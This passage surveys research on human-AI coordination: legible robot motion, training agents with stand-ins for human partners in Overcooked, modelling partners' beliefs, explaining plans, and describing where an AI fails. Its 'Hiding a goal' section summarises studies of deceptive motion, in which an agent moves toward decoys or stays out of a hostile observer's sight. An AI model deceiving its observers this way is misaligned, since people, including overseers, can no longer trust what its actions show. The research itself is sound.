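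In *task planning*, an agent chooses a sequence of actions, such as opening a cupboard and taking out a plate. Yammanuru and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati for cases where an observer can see only some effects of each action. A cooperative agent chooses and orders its actions so that what the observer sees is consistent with at most a fixed number of goals.

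Suppose a kitchen robot could be making either toast or a cheese sandwich. Taking out the bread fits both goals, while taking out the cheese fits only the sandwich. If the robot is making a sandwich, it can make its plan more legible by taking out the cheese first. This may take no extra work, unlike a physical detour, because the robot needs both ingredients anyway.

Persiani and Hellström applied a similar idea to a robot that announces parts of its plan. Their program picks which actions to announce by how much each would increase the observer's belief in the correct plan. In a user study, people guessed the robot's intention much sooner from these announcements than when the robot announced its actions in order or in reverse. The most informative actions were usually those that directly achieved part of the goal.

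### Learning legibility from examples

Many robots now learn to move by imitating examples. A *diffusion policy* is a neural network trained to remove random noise added to recorded movements. It can then turn pure noise into a new movement towards a given goal. By default, it reproduces the mix of direct and roundabout movements in its training examples, so researchers have looked for ways to request legible ones.

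In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) label each training path with a legibility score from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). After training, a user can request any score in that range. In simulated reaching tasks, the program's motion at the highest setting was about as legible as that of an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, and it always reached its target. Adjusting the score could be useful when a robot must move quickly or is working with someone who already knows its goal.

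Jacquet Crétides and colleagues have the robot decide when to be legible. Their program draws an ellipse around the route to the target. If another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, the robot moves legibly, and otherwise it moves efficiently. They trained separate small networks on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of a set of computer-generated paths.

They compared the program with their own reproduction of Legibility Diffuser, on scales where higher is better. In a simulated reaching task with ambiguous scenes, the new program scored lower on distance from the wrong object (0.70 compared with 0.89) but much higher on efficiency (0.43 compared with 0.13). In clear scenes, its efficiency rose to 0.80, compared with 0.31 for Legibility Diffuser. At least by these measures, this addresses the complaint that legible robots make pointless detours.

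The program also ran on a real arm, but neither study tested whether people could infer the goals. Both studies used scenes with only two possible goals, and the results with clutter suggest that success in such scenes may not carry over to a crowded table. A policy trained on paths that a formula rates as legible will also inherit any mistakes in the formula.

### Several observers

A movement that is clear from one side of a room may be ambiguous or invisible from the other. Yammanuru and colleagues describe studies by Amirian and colleagues and by Taylor and colleagues in which a robot waiter has to show diners whose table it is approaching. The planners account for where each diner is and which way they are facing, and favour paths that stay in view.

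Yammanuru and colleagues give a simulated example in which ignoring the observer's view made a path less legible than a straight line. The path was planned to be as legible as possible, but it swung away from the other goals and out of the observer's view. Based only on what the observer saw, its legibility score was 0.33, compared with 0.44 for the straight line. A path planned with the observer's view in mind scored 0.45, only slightly better than the straight line, because staying in view meant moving towards the wrong goals.

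With several observers, the program takes a weighted sum of their scores, so a good path for the group may be unclear to one of its members. The program also assumes that each observer's view is known and that observers stay in place, which isn't true of people walking around a restaurant.

### Hiding a goal

An agent that can calculate how to reveal its goal can use the same formula to hide it. Yammanuru and colleagues define *illegibility* as one minus legibility and give negative weights to observers from whom the agent should hide its goal.

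Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa described three kinds of misleading movement in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014). An agent can exaggerate its movement towards a decoy, keep switching between goals, or keep all the goals equally likely. In the original example with two goals, an agent going to A could move one unit towards B, which would lead an observer to give B a probability of 0.69. Or it could move straight ahead to (0, 4) before turning right. The observer couldn't tell which goal it was heading for until it turned, but its path would be 40% longer.

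Yammanuru and colleagues tested a decoy strategy in a simulation with goals in opposite directions. Partway through the movement, the observer model assigned a probability close to 1 to the decoy, and it didn't switch to the correct goal until about step 30 of 40. In another simulation, the agent did better by staying out of the hostile observer's sight. But when a friendly and a hostile observer can see the same area, misleading one also misleads the other.

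These simulated observers don't account for deception. A person who suspects it should draw weaker conclusions from the agent's movements. If they think the agent is as likely to fake its first move as to make it honestly, they learn nothing from a move towards B, because an honest agent going to B and a deceptive one going to A would both make it. Honest agents also find it harder to convey their goals, because legible movements stop being informative if people can't tell honest agents from deceptive ones.

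Misleading movement also misleads observers only while they have to guess where it will end. In the shape-sorting experiment by Wang and colleagues, the misleading arm first moved towards holes it wasn't going to use, but this made no significant difference to how accurately people judged when to correct it. They could wait to see where it ended up. A driver deciding whether to pull out in front of a robotaxi has to act before its movement is complete, so a misleading start could do much more harm.

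## Training agents with models of human partners

A robot that plans legible movements relies on a formula for what people expect. An agent can also learn to fit people by practising with programs that stand in for them. The researcher chooses a set of training partners, *D*, and uses reinforcement learning to look for the policy π that scores best with them on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim D}\; J(\pi, \mu).$$

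Here μ is one partner's policy, and *J*(π, μ) is the average score the agent and that partner get when they play together. In self-play, *D* contains only a copy of the agent.

Suppose two cooks make ten trips around a ring-shaped kitchen. They earn a point for each trip if they go the same way round and nothing if they collide. Half of all people always go clockwise and the rest always go anticlockwise. An agent that trained with a copy of itself and learned to go clockwise will score 10 with half of people and 0 with the rest, for an average of 5. An agent that trained with both kinds of partner can guess on the first trip and copy its partner after that, for an average of 9.5.

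### The Overcooked kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), turned the video game Overcooked into a test of this idea, and most later studies use their version. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Unlike Hanabi players, both cooks can see everything, but they can't talk. The five standard kitchens pose different problems:

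- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* puts one cook closer to the onions and the other closer to the serving area, so they do best by dividing the work.
- *Coordination Ring* makes the cooks travel around a loop, where they collide if they go in opposite directions.
- *Forced Coordination* separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
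- *Counter Circuit* has a long way round, and the best plan is to pass onions across the counter.

### Learning from recorded players

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the recordings in half. They used each half to make a human proxy by *behaviour cloning*, which trains a neural network to predict what a person did in each situation. The agent practised with one proxy, and the researchers kept the other for testing.

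The proxies sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into their partner over and over, so the researchers added a rule that made a stuck proxy take a random action. The proxies also played much worse than people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

To train the agent, the researchers treated the proxy as part of the kitchen environment. The agent started with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the proxy. Only the proxy had to imitate the people in the recordings, so the agent could find a better way of playing than theirs.

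When paired with the test proxy, this agent scored far higher than agents trained by self-play. The researchers then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The proxy-trained agent again scored higher overall than the self-play agent (p = .01), and it also scored higher than an agent from a group that had trained together (p < .01). It beat both in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

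Self-play agents in Coordination Ring usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The proxy-trained agent stuck to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to go whichever way the person went when carrying onions. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and would wait there for soup while the person was filling the bottom one.

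The advantage was smaller with people than with the test proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people learn an agent's habits and work around them, which a proxy can't do. In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when someone was blocking it, so people learned to stay out of the way.

Relying too closely on a proxy can also hurt an agent's performance. The researchers tested a planning program that worked out nearly optimal moves for a given partner. It did well when it had an exact model of its test partner. But when it planned for the training proxy and was then paired with the test proxy, it got stuck in loops, even though both proxies imitated people from the same group.

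It is less clear that the agent benefited from learning about people in particular. The proxy behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so practising with it may have prepared the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agent trained in a group had also met various partners and still did badly. But agents that train together tend to become alike, so its partners may have varied little.

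### Partners of varied skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), tested whether variety alone would be enough. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Each starts from different random numbers, so they settle on different conventions.
2. Save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half of its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
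3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to score as well as possible with all of them. The partners can't change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers compared this with versions that left out the early copies. The table shows the average number of soups delivered with partners the agent hadn't worked with before.

| Partners in training | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
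|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages of training | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, but with different kinds of network | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The agent performed much worse when it trained without the early, less skilled copies of its partners. An agent trained only with experts gets no practice with partners who make mistakes, such as forgetting the onions. Removing the early copies also left a third as many partners, which may explain some of the drop.

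In a study with 114 people recruited through Prolific, the fictitious co-play agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a group, or with a human proxy, and people preferred it. So an agent doesn't need human data to work better with people, and some of the benefit that Carroll and colleagues found may have come from variety among the training partners.

However, the comparison put the human proxy at a disadvantage. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games in each kitchen and used half of the data to build a separate proxy for testing. More recordings might have produced a better training partner.

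Fictitious co-play assumes that people's habits and mistakes resemble those of some agent in the pool. This is plausible for a habit such as which way someone goes around a ring, since there are only two directions. It is less plausible for mistakes, because a beginner who misreads the recipe may not behave much like a half-trained network.

### Generating new partners

A pool of 96 partners still leaves gaps, and a single human proxy mixes many people into one. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, trained a program that can produce new partners in any number. It is a *variational autoencoder*, which has two parts. An encoder reads the record of a game, τ, and summarises a player's style as a short list of numbers, *z*. A decoder then uses *z* and the game so far to predict the player's next action, *a*. Training maximises

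$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, so *z* must capture what distinguishes one player from another, such as skill, speed or a favourite route. The second term penalises styles that stray from a standard bell curve, and β sets the size of the penalty. The researchers can therefore draw a new *z* from the bell curve and get a playable partner that may not match anyone in the data. The agent plays with a new partner generated this way in each practice game.

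The program can learn from games between people, between simulated agents, or both. When human games are scarce, researchers can first train it on many simulated ones. They then find the average *z* of the human games and draw new partners from a bell curve centred on that average. These partners still vary, but they play more like people.

In tests with people, this approach improved on earlier methods whether the program had learned from simulated or human games. Liang and colleagues also found that training on human data worked very well, particularly in a new, more complicated kitchen, which contradicts the 2021 result. The new kitchen may explain part of the conflict. A complicated kitchen allows more ways to play, so a pool of self-play agents is less likely to cover the ways people play.

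The method assumes that each person keeps the same style throughout a game and that this style is close to those in the data. If people change how they play in response to the agent, a single *z* can't describe them well.

### Varying the kitchen

An agent can also train in many different kitchens. A rule such as "always use the top pot" is useless when the pots are somewhere else, so the agent has to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Jha and colleagues that trained an agent through self-play in many computer-generated kitchens. The agent worked better with people, although it had practised only with itself. This method assumes that people will share the habits that work in many kitchens.

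That assumption can fail. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents this way and found that the agents still disagreed. At one spot in Counter Circuit, for example, some agents carrying an onion preferred to go left and others preferred the pot above them. The researchers therefore combined the two kinds of variety. They saved agents like these at early, middle and late stages of training and used them as partners for a new agent in many kitchens. The new agent also learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's move.

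In the human study, 73 people from Prolific each played one game of 200 time steps with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, even though it had never trained in either kitchen. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get a similar effect without building new kitchens. They train partners that lose points for entering certain situations:

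$$\tilde r = r - \alpha \quad \text{if the next situation is blocked, and } \tilde r = r \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward and α is the penalty. In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner approaches a blocked situation. A partner that must avoid the left side of the ring learns to go round the right. The method gradually stops blocking situations that are essential to the task, such as picking up a dish, because a partner that can't reach them isn't useful. The agent then practises in the ordinary kitchen, sometimes with these partners and sometimes with a copy of itself.

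In Coordination Ring, separately trained agents of this kind averaged 316 points together, compared with 175 for agents trained in varied kitchens, 166 for fictitious co-play and 41 for self-play. Forty people then played 60-second games without knowing which agent they had. The new agent got the highest scores in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. People also rated it highest for how smoothly they worked together.

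Kang and colleagues adjusted their method's settings for each environment but used the published versions of the other methods, which could explain some of their method's lead. They also didn't compare it with Zhang and colleagues' agent, so we can't tell which works better with people.

### Partners who hold beliefs about the agent

The partners in all these methods can respond to the agent's position but, unlike people, don't infer what it is trying to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) shows why this difference matters with a small example. A person and an AI need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, and each can fetch one. They can't talk, but they can see each other move.

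Suppose (with invented distances) that the AI is 3 steps from the hydrant and 12 from the extinguisher, while the person is 5 steps from the hydrant and 8 from the extinguisher. If the AI assumes that the person will take the nearest tool whatever the AI does, it has to fetch the extinguisher, and the team is ready after 12 steps. If it heads for the hydrant instead, the person may notice and go for the extinguisher. Even if the person first takes one step toward the hydrant and has to step back, the team is then ready after 10 steps.

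The person might not respond. Suppose the AI then has to turn back and the team needs 14 steps. Heading for the hydrant is better on average if the person is more than 50% likely to respond.

To estimate this chance, an agent needs a model of what the person believes. Yu and colleagues built one in two levels:

- A *level-0* player pursues a goal without thinking about what the other player is doing.
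- A *level-1* player assumes that the other player is level-0 and infers their goal from their moves.

The inference is a form of inverse planning. If λ(*g*) is the person's initial belief that the AI has goal *g*, their belief after seeing it take actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>t</sub> is

$$B(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \propto \lambda(g) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi_0(a_i \mid s_i, g),$$

where π₀ is the level-0 policy and *s*<sub>i</sub> is the situation at each step.

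Many models of this kind assume that a level-0 player takes the shortest path. Yu and colleagues instead learned the level-0 policy, π₀, from 190 people who moved around a grid towards assigned goals. The learned policy correctly predicted 79% of the moves of people who weren't in the training data, compared with 45% for the shortest path.

In a second experiment, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and guessed which of two goals each player was heading for. They were right only about 55% to 60% of the time when the player took the shortest path or moved as people do. They did better when the researchers had trained the player to make its goal clear, and best when that training used the learned version of π₀. So agents can signal their goals more clearly when they are trained with a model of what people infer from their moves.

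The main experiment used a coordination game on an 8-by-8 grid. The person and the AI could each reach a star and a triangle, and they scored only if both reached the same shape. The researchers first ran simulations with three kinds of partner: one trained by self-play, a level-0 player and a level-1 player. The scores below are for two agents, one trained with level-0 partners and the other with level-1 partners.

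| Simulated partner | Agent trained with level-0 partners | Agent trained with level-1 partners |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Level-0 (ignores the agent's goal) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Level-1 (infers the agent's goal) | 0.66 | 0.77 |

An agent that expects its partner to infer its goal scores about 0.11 points higher with a level-1 partner, and about 0.06 lower with a level-0 partner, than it would without that expectation. If all partners are one or the other, the expectation therefore raises the agent's average score when more than about a third of them are level-1.

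Yu and colleagues then had 400 people each play 30 games with one of five agents. The agent trained with level-1 partners did best, and significantly better than the one trained with level-0 partners (p < .0001). The agent trained with level-0 partners did not do significantly better than a fictitious co-play agent. So in this game, modelling what people believe about the agent helped more than modelling only how they move.

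This is puzzling if people can hardly tell where an agent is going. The agent may have learned to make its goal clear, since this helps with a level-1 partner. Or it may have learned to commit early, so that people could see where it had gone and follow. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Yu and colleagues also treat people's ways of moving and inferring as fixed, although someone who plays 30 games may get better at both.

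### Training in levels

People also adapt to an agent over several games, and practising with many fixed partners may not prepare the agent for this. In the ring example, an agent could learn to stand aside until the way is clear and score, say, 7 with every partner without learning anything about them. Training two adaptive agents together has the opposite problem, because they can develop a private code.

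In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by training agents one level at a time. They use a version of Overcooked in which the cooks can make any of three salads. Each cook adds one ingredient, and the dish fails if the ingredients don't belong together.

- *Level 0* consists of fixed cooks, each of which sticks to one recipe whatever its partner does.
- *Level 1* agents train with several level 0 cooks. They don't know in advance which recipe their partner will make, so they learn to wait, watch and follow.
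- *Level 2* agents train with several level 1 agents, which the researchers have frozen so that they can still adapt during a game but no longer learn new habits. These partners wait for someone to start, so the level 2 agent learns to take the lead.

Two level 1 agents might wait for each other indefinitely, and two leaders who chose recipes at random and never switched would agree only a third of the time. A leader and a follower can succeed every time. In simulated games where every cook could make every salad, the level 2 agent chose a recipe before its partner 80% of the time, and when it did, the partner adopted its choice 84% of the time.

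Biswas and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, this training can't produce private codes. The fixed cooks at level 0 don't use a code, and each new agent learns with partners that can't change, so agent and partner can't invent one together. In their experiments, agents that had trained together always succeeded with their own partners but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs. For agents trained in levels, success fell by 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners.

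The proof assumes that someone has written level 0 policies that don't use arbitrary signals, and that a single policy can do as well as possible with every partner at the level below. These assumptions are reasonable for a game with three salads, but it would be much harder to write a level 0 partner for every way of editing a document.

Level 2 agents succeeded in 82% of games with new level 1 partners, compared with 63% for agents that used the same kind of network but had trained only with fixed cooks. Training in levels also improved all five other designs the researchers tried. But the new partners had learned in the same way as the training partners, which gave the level 2 agents an advantage, and people might not behave like level 1 agents at all.

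The researchers therefore had 25 people play ten games with the level 2 agent and ten with PACE, an existing agent that tries to identify its partner's type.

| Measure | Level 2 agent | PACE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a successful delivery | 79.6% | 52.0% | .024 |
| Rating for adapting to the person | 4.42 | 2.56 | .018 |
| Rating for taking the initiative | 4.24 | 2.92 | Not significant |
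| Time pressure that people felt | 4.92 | 6.64 | .001 |

The success rate also rose over each set of five games with the level 2 agent but stayed flat with PACE (p = .008 for the difference). These results are encouraging, but the study was small, and the two agents differed in design as well as in how they had trained. In simulation, PACE's success rate rose from 56% to 83% when it trained in levels too, so a second human study could compare the two versions of PACE.

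### When deeper reasoning doesn't help

Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (2025), tested a similar idea and found no benefit. In their game, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. Sometimes they save more people by going to the same room, where the firefighter can hold back the flames, and sometimes by splitting up. In other cases, the same room is the better choice for each of them, whatever the other does.

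The agents used a model of human learning in which a person judges an option by remembering how similar ones turned out, with recent memories counting for more. The level-1 agent learned only from its own choices and their results. The level-2 agent also used this kind of memory to predict which room its partner would choose, then picked the room that went best with that choice.

In simulations, a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent did better together than two agents of the same level, especially when the pair needed to go to different rooms. The researchers then recruited 240 people on Mechanical Turk to play 90 rounds each, and analysed the results of 194. The scores below run from 0, the worst possible result in each round, to 1, the best.

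| Partner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.54 |
| Level-1 agent | 0.65 |
| Level-2 agent | 0.64 |
| Optimal partner | 0.86 |

The level-2 agent was no better than the level-1 agent (p = .246), although there was plenty of room for improvement, most likely because it couldn't predict people well enough. Even by the end of the experiment, its model predicted only 65% of their choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers adjusted the model to each person after the experiment, its accuracy rose to 80% by the fifth set of three rounds.

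The researchers then replayed people's choices with a level-2 agent that used the adjusted models. The agent's score improved in rounds where the partners needed to go to different rooms. This is weak evidence that the agent would help in practice, because the researchers had adjusted each model to the same choices they replayed, and the recorded players couldn't react to anything the agent did differently.

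This result is consistent with the other two studies. Seow and colleagues hid the partner's choices from people, so participants couldn't infer the agent's goal or learn to follow it. In the grid and salad games, people could watch the agent, and its moves could influence them. An agent that has to predict a person but can't influence them needs a much better model of that person.

### Easier to predict or better at adapting?

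An agent can fit people better by becoming easier to predict or by adapting to what they do. For example, if an agent playing a cook always goes clockwise around the kitchen, anyone can predict it perfectly after a few collisions, and the team does well because the person has done all the adapting. A cook that follows the person's direction may do equally well because the agent has adapted. Most of the measures in these studies can't show whether the person or the agent adapted.

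| Measure | If the agent is easier to predict | If the agent adapts better |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score | Rises | Rises |
| Collisions | Fall | Fall |
| Frustration | Falls | Falls |
| Accuracy of people's guesses about its next move | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| How much its moves depend on who its partner is | No change | Rises |

The fourth measure could rise or fall when an agent adapts. The agent's behaviour varies more, which can make it harder to predict, but a person who realises that the agent will follow their lead can predict it well.

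Zhang and colleagues have some of the best evidence that an agent adapts to its partner. In one situation in the Coordination Ring kitchen, the nearest pot held one onion and another pot held two. With a skilled partner, their agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot, apparently because it could count on the partner to add another. With a weak partner, it more often walked to the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. In all five kitchens, its choices depended on the partner's skill by more than chance would explain. The partners were simulated, so we don't know how much this adaptation contributed to the agent's scores with people.

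The ratings are harder to interpret. The survey asked people whether each agent was consistent, seemed human-like and adapted to them, but Zhang and colleagues discuss only the answers on adaptation, frustration and getting in the way. The consistency ratings would be particularly useful, because an agent that adapts more might seem less consistent. Even then, those ratings judge the agent's past behaviour and may not reflect whether people could predict its next move.

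People rated the level 2 agent in the salad game as more adaptive than PACE, although in simulation it had mostly learned to choose first and let its partner follow. It may have behaved differently with people. But when a game goes smoothly, people may also credit the agent with adapting even if they were the ones who adapted. The rise in success over five games is similarly ambiguous, because both the agent and the person could have been learning.

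Researchers could measure predictability in these experiments by pausing the game and asking people what the agent will do next, as the shared autonomy study did with a robot's target. To measure adaptation, they could regularly erase the agent's memory of its partner for half of the participants. If scores fell while people's predictions stayed equally accurate, the agent's adaptation must have been helping. If the agent kept its lead over self-play without that memory, its general habits would better explain the lead.

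### Short games with volunteers

The length of a game affects which kind of agent looks best. In a 60-second game, people have little time to learn an unfamiliar agent's habits, so an agent they can play with without such learning has an advantage. With longer play, people might get used to the self-play agent's fixed routes and narrow the gap. Carroll and colleagues saw people adapt to the agent in this way within a game. But an adaptive agent would also have longer to learn about its partner, so the gap could grow instead. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues met each agent only once, which is very different from working with the same agent every day.

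Most of the participants were online volunteers paid a few dollars to play. Seow and colleagues excluded 46 of their 240 participants for failing attention checks or giving nonsensical answers. Careless players make any model of people look less accurate, and they may respond less to what an agent is doing than people sharing a real kitchen with it would. The studies show that training an agent with better stand-ins for people improves a stranger's first few games with it. To find out whether the benefit lasts, researchers would need to bring the same people back for several weeks and compare the results with those for an agent trained by self-play.

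## Explaining the agent and keeping it consistent across updates

Training can bring an agent's behaviour closer to what people expect, but an agent sometimes has information that its partner doesn't. Its best plan may then look like a mistake, even to someone who has worked with it for years.

### Acting as expected or explaining

An agent can do what the person expects, or it can tell the person something that makes its plan understandable. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, call these *model-following* and *model-communication*. They count legible movement as communication because it changes what a person believes, even though it uses no words.

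*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) develops both options for agents that plan. Such an agent has a model of its task, which covers the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The person has their own version of this model, which may be wrong.

*Explicability* is how closely a plan matches the plan the person would expect, given the person's own model of the agent and its task. If the person expects the cheapest plan, we can measure how inexplicable a plan π is by

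$$I(\pi) = C_H(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} C_H(\pi'),$$

where *C*<sub>H</sub>(π) is what the plan would cost if the person's model were right. A score of zero means that the person can't think of a better plan. *Model reconciliation* means correcting the person's model until the agent's best plan is also the best plan in the corrected model.

Suppose a robot can take any of three routes to carry a parcel across a building while a supervisor follows it on a map.

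| Route | Actual time | Time in the supervisor's model |
|---|---|---|
| East corridor | 60 seconds, because the robot must push through boxes that block it | 20 seconds |
| West corridor | 30 seconds | Impossible, because the supervisor thinks the door is locked |
| Courtyard | 40 seconds | 40 seconds |

The robot's best route is the west corridor, but the supervisor expects it to go east. If the robot reports only that boxes block the east corridor, the supervisor will expect it to cross the courtyard. If it reports only that the west door is open, the supervisor will still think the east corridor is faster. The robot therefore has to report both facts, which Sreedharan and colleagues call a *minimally complete explanation*, the shortest explanation that makes the robot's plan the best one in the supervisor's corrected model. The supervisor may also be wrong about a lift on another floor,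 but the robot doesn't need to mention that.

Explaining also takes time. Suppose we count each fact explained as equivalent to *b* seconds of the robot's time. The robot has three ways to give the supervisor no reason to be surprised.

| Route taken | What the robot explains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| West corridor | Both facts | 30 + 2*b* |
| Courtyard | Boxes block the east corridor | 40 + *b* |
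| East corridor | Nothing | 60 |

The robot should choose the west corridor if *b* is below 10, the courtyard if *b* is between 10 and 20, and the east corridor if *b* is above 20. A robot that can send a message instantly should therefore take its best route and explain, while one with a poor radio link might do better to push through the boxes.

The robot could also accept some surprise. Sreedharan and colleagues describe *balanced planning*, in which an agent chooses a plan π and an explanation *E* together to minimise

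$$\alpha\, C_R(\pi) + \beta\, C(E) + \gamma\, I(\pi \text{ after } E).$$

*C*<sub>R</sub>(π) is the plan's real cost, *C*(*E*) is the cost of explaining, and the last term is the inexplicability that remains after the explanation. The weights α, β and γ set how much each cost matters. If α and β are 1, γ is 0.5 and *b* is 25, the robot should cross the courtyard without explaining. The trip takes 40 seconds, and the supervisor thinks it is 20 seconds longer than necessary, so the total is 40 + 0.5 × 20 = 50. If a puzzled supervisor might press the emergency stop, the designer should make γ much higher.

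### How much to explain

A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot with an arm and an adjustable torso. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so its plan for moving a block is to pick the block up, tuck the arm, drive and put the block down.

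A person who knows none of this will wonder why the robot tucks its arm. The shortest explanation is that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked. But if the person later learns that the torso must also be down, they will think the plan is missing a step. The robot could instead explain that it must lower its torso before moving and that tucking the arm does this. That explanation is longer, but nothing else the person learns about the robot will undermine it.

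Sreedharan and colleagues also describe experiments in which people supervised a simulated robot on one floor of a building. Participants judged whether the robot's plans were valid and as short as possible, and could ask for details missing from their map. After the explanations, most judged the plans correctly, and most found the explanations easy to understand. In other experiments, participants had to explain a plan to someone with a different map. When asked to say as little as possible, most gave minimally complete explanations. This suggests that people naturally explain plans the way the theory describes, at least when the disagreement is about a map.

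The method is harder to apply when the agent doesn't know what the person believes. In the building example, the robot chose its two facts by comparing its own map with the supervisor's. A coding agent has no list of what a developer believes about a project. A person can also have all the facts and still not see why a plan is best, because there are too many alternatives to work through. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting people ask about a particular alternative ("why not go through the courtyard?"), so the agent only has to compare two plans.

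Model reconciliation also makes the person's model agree with the agent's, which may be wrong. Suppose someone has cleared the boxes since the robot last checked. Then the supervisor was right about the east corridor, and the robot's explanation gives them a false belief and slows the delivery. Zahedi and colleagues allow for this by adding a true model of the task that neither the person nor the agent knows, and by including people's corrections to the agent as well as its explanations to them. The robot should therefore explain in a way that the supervisor can dispute, for example by saying when it last saw the boxes.

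### Telling people where an AI fails

Designers can also correct people's mental models in advance by telling them which cases an AI tends to get wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) calls such statements *behaviour descriptions*, for example "our system incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time." They describe what an AI tends to do, whereas most explainable AI research tries to show why it gave a particular answer.

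Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them among three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. Each participant judged 30 items. In each task, a third worked alone, a third saw an AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus behaviour descriptions for the AI's two weak spots. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its accuracy.

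| Items | AI's accuracy | Reviews | Satellite images | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 without descriptions | 95% | Any | Any | Any |
| 5 from the first weak spot | 40% | Under 50 words | Clouds and glaciers | Two kinds of wren |
| 5 from the second weak spot | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Meadows and golf courses | Two kinds of woodpecker |

On the reviews, people with behaviour descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and on the birds they were about 8 points more accurate. They did no better on the satellite images, which people could already label with about 90% accuracy. Their overall accuracy was not reliably higher on any task than that of people who saw the AI's answers without descriptions. The study had about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

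The descriptions clearly helped with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted the AI's mistakes. People who also had the descriptions avoided this because they could tell the two birds apart and needed only a warning.

The warnings didn't noticeably help with the reviews, where people had little idea of the right answer themselves. A review is either real or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the other ten would have got 26 out of 30 right. Always following it would have got 22, and participants averaged fewer than that even with the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably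 wrong. A description such as "choose the opposite answer for these reviews" might have worked better.

### When more reliance helps

Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that people with descriptions relied more on the AI for items that had no description. This would make sense, since someone who knows where an AI fails has less reason to doubt it elsewhere, but the evidence is weak. On those items, both groups with an AI did better than people working alone, and the researchers report no reliable difference between the two groups. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI didn't differ either.

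If the effect is real, its value depends on whether the descriptions cover all the important weaknesses. Suppose a developer describes two weak spots but misses a third. Of 100 cases without a warning, 10 fall in the missed weak spot, and the AI is right on 20% of those and 95% of the other 90. A person working alone would be right 80% of the time in both groups.

| | Person's expected errors | AI's expected errors |
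|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary cases | 18 | 4.5 |
| 10 cases in the missed weak spot | 2 | 8 |

If the person relies on the AI whenever there is no warning, they avoid 13.5 errors but make 6 new ones. This is better than working alone if all errors are equally serious, but worse if an error in the missed weak spot does more than 2.25 times as much harm as an ordinary one. People can easily take the absence of a warning as reassurance, so developers should say which kinds of cases they have tested.

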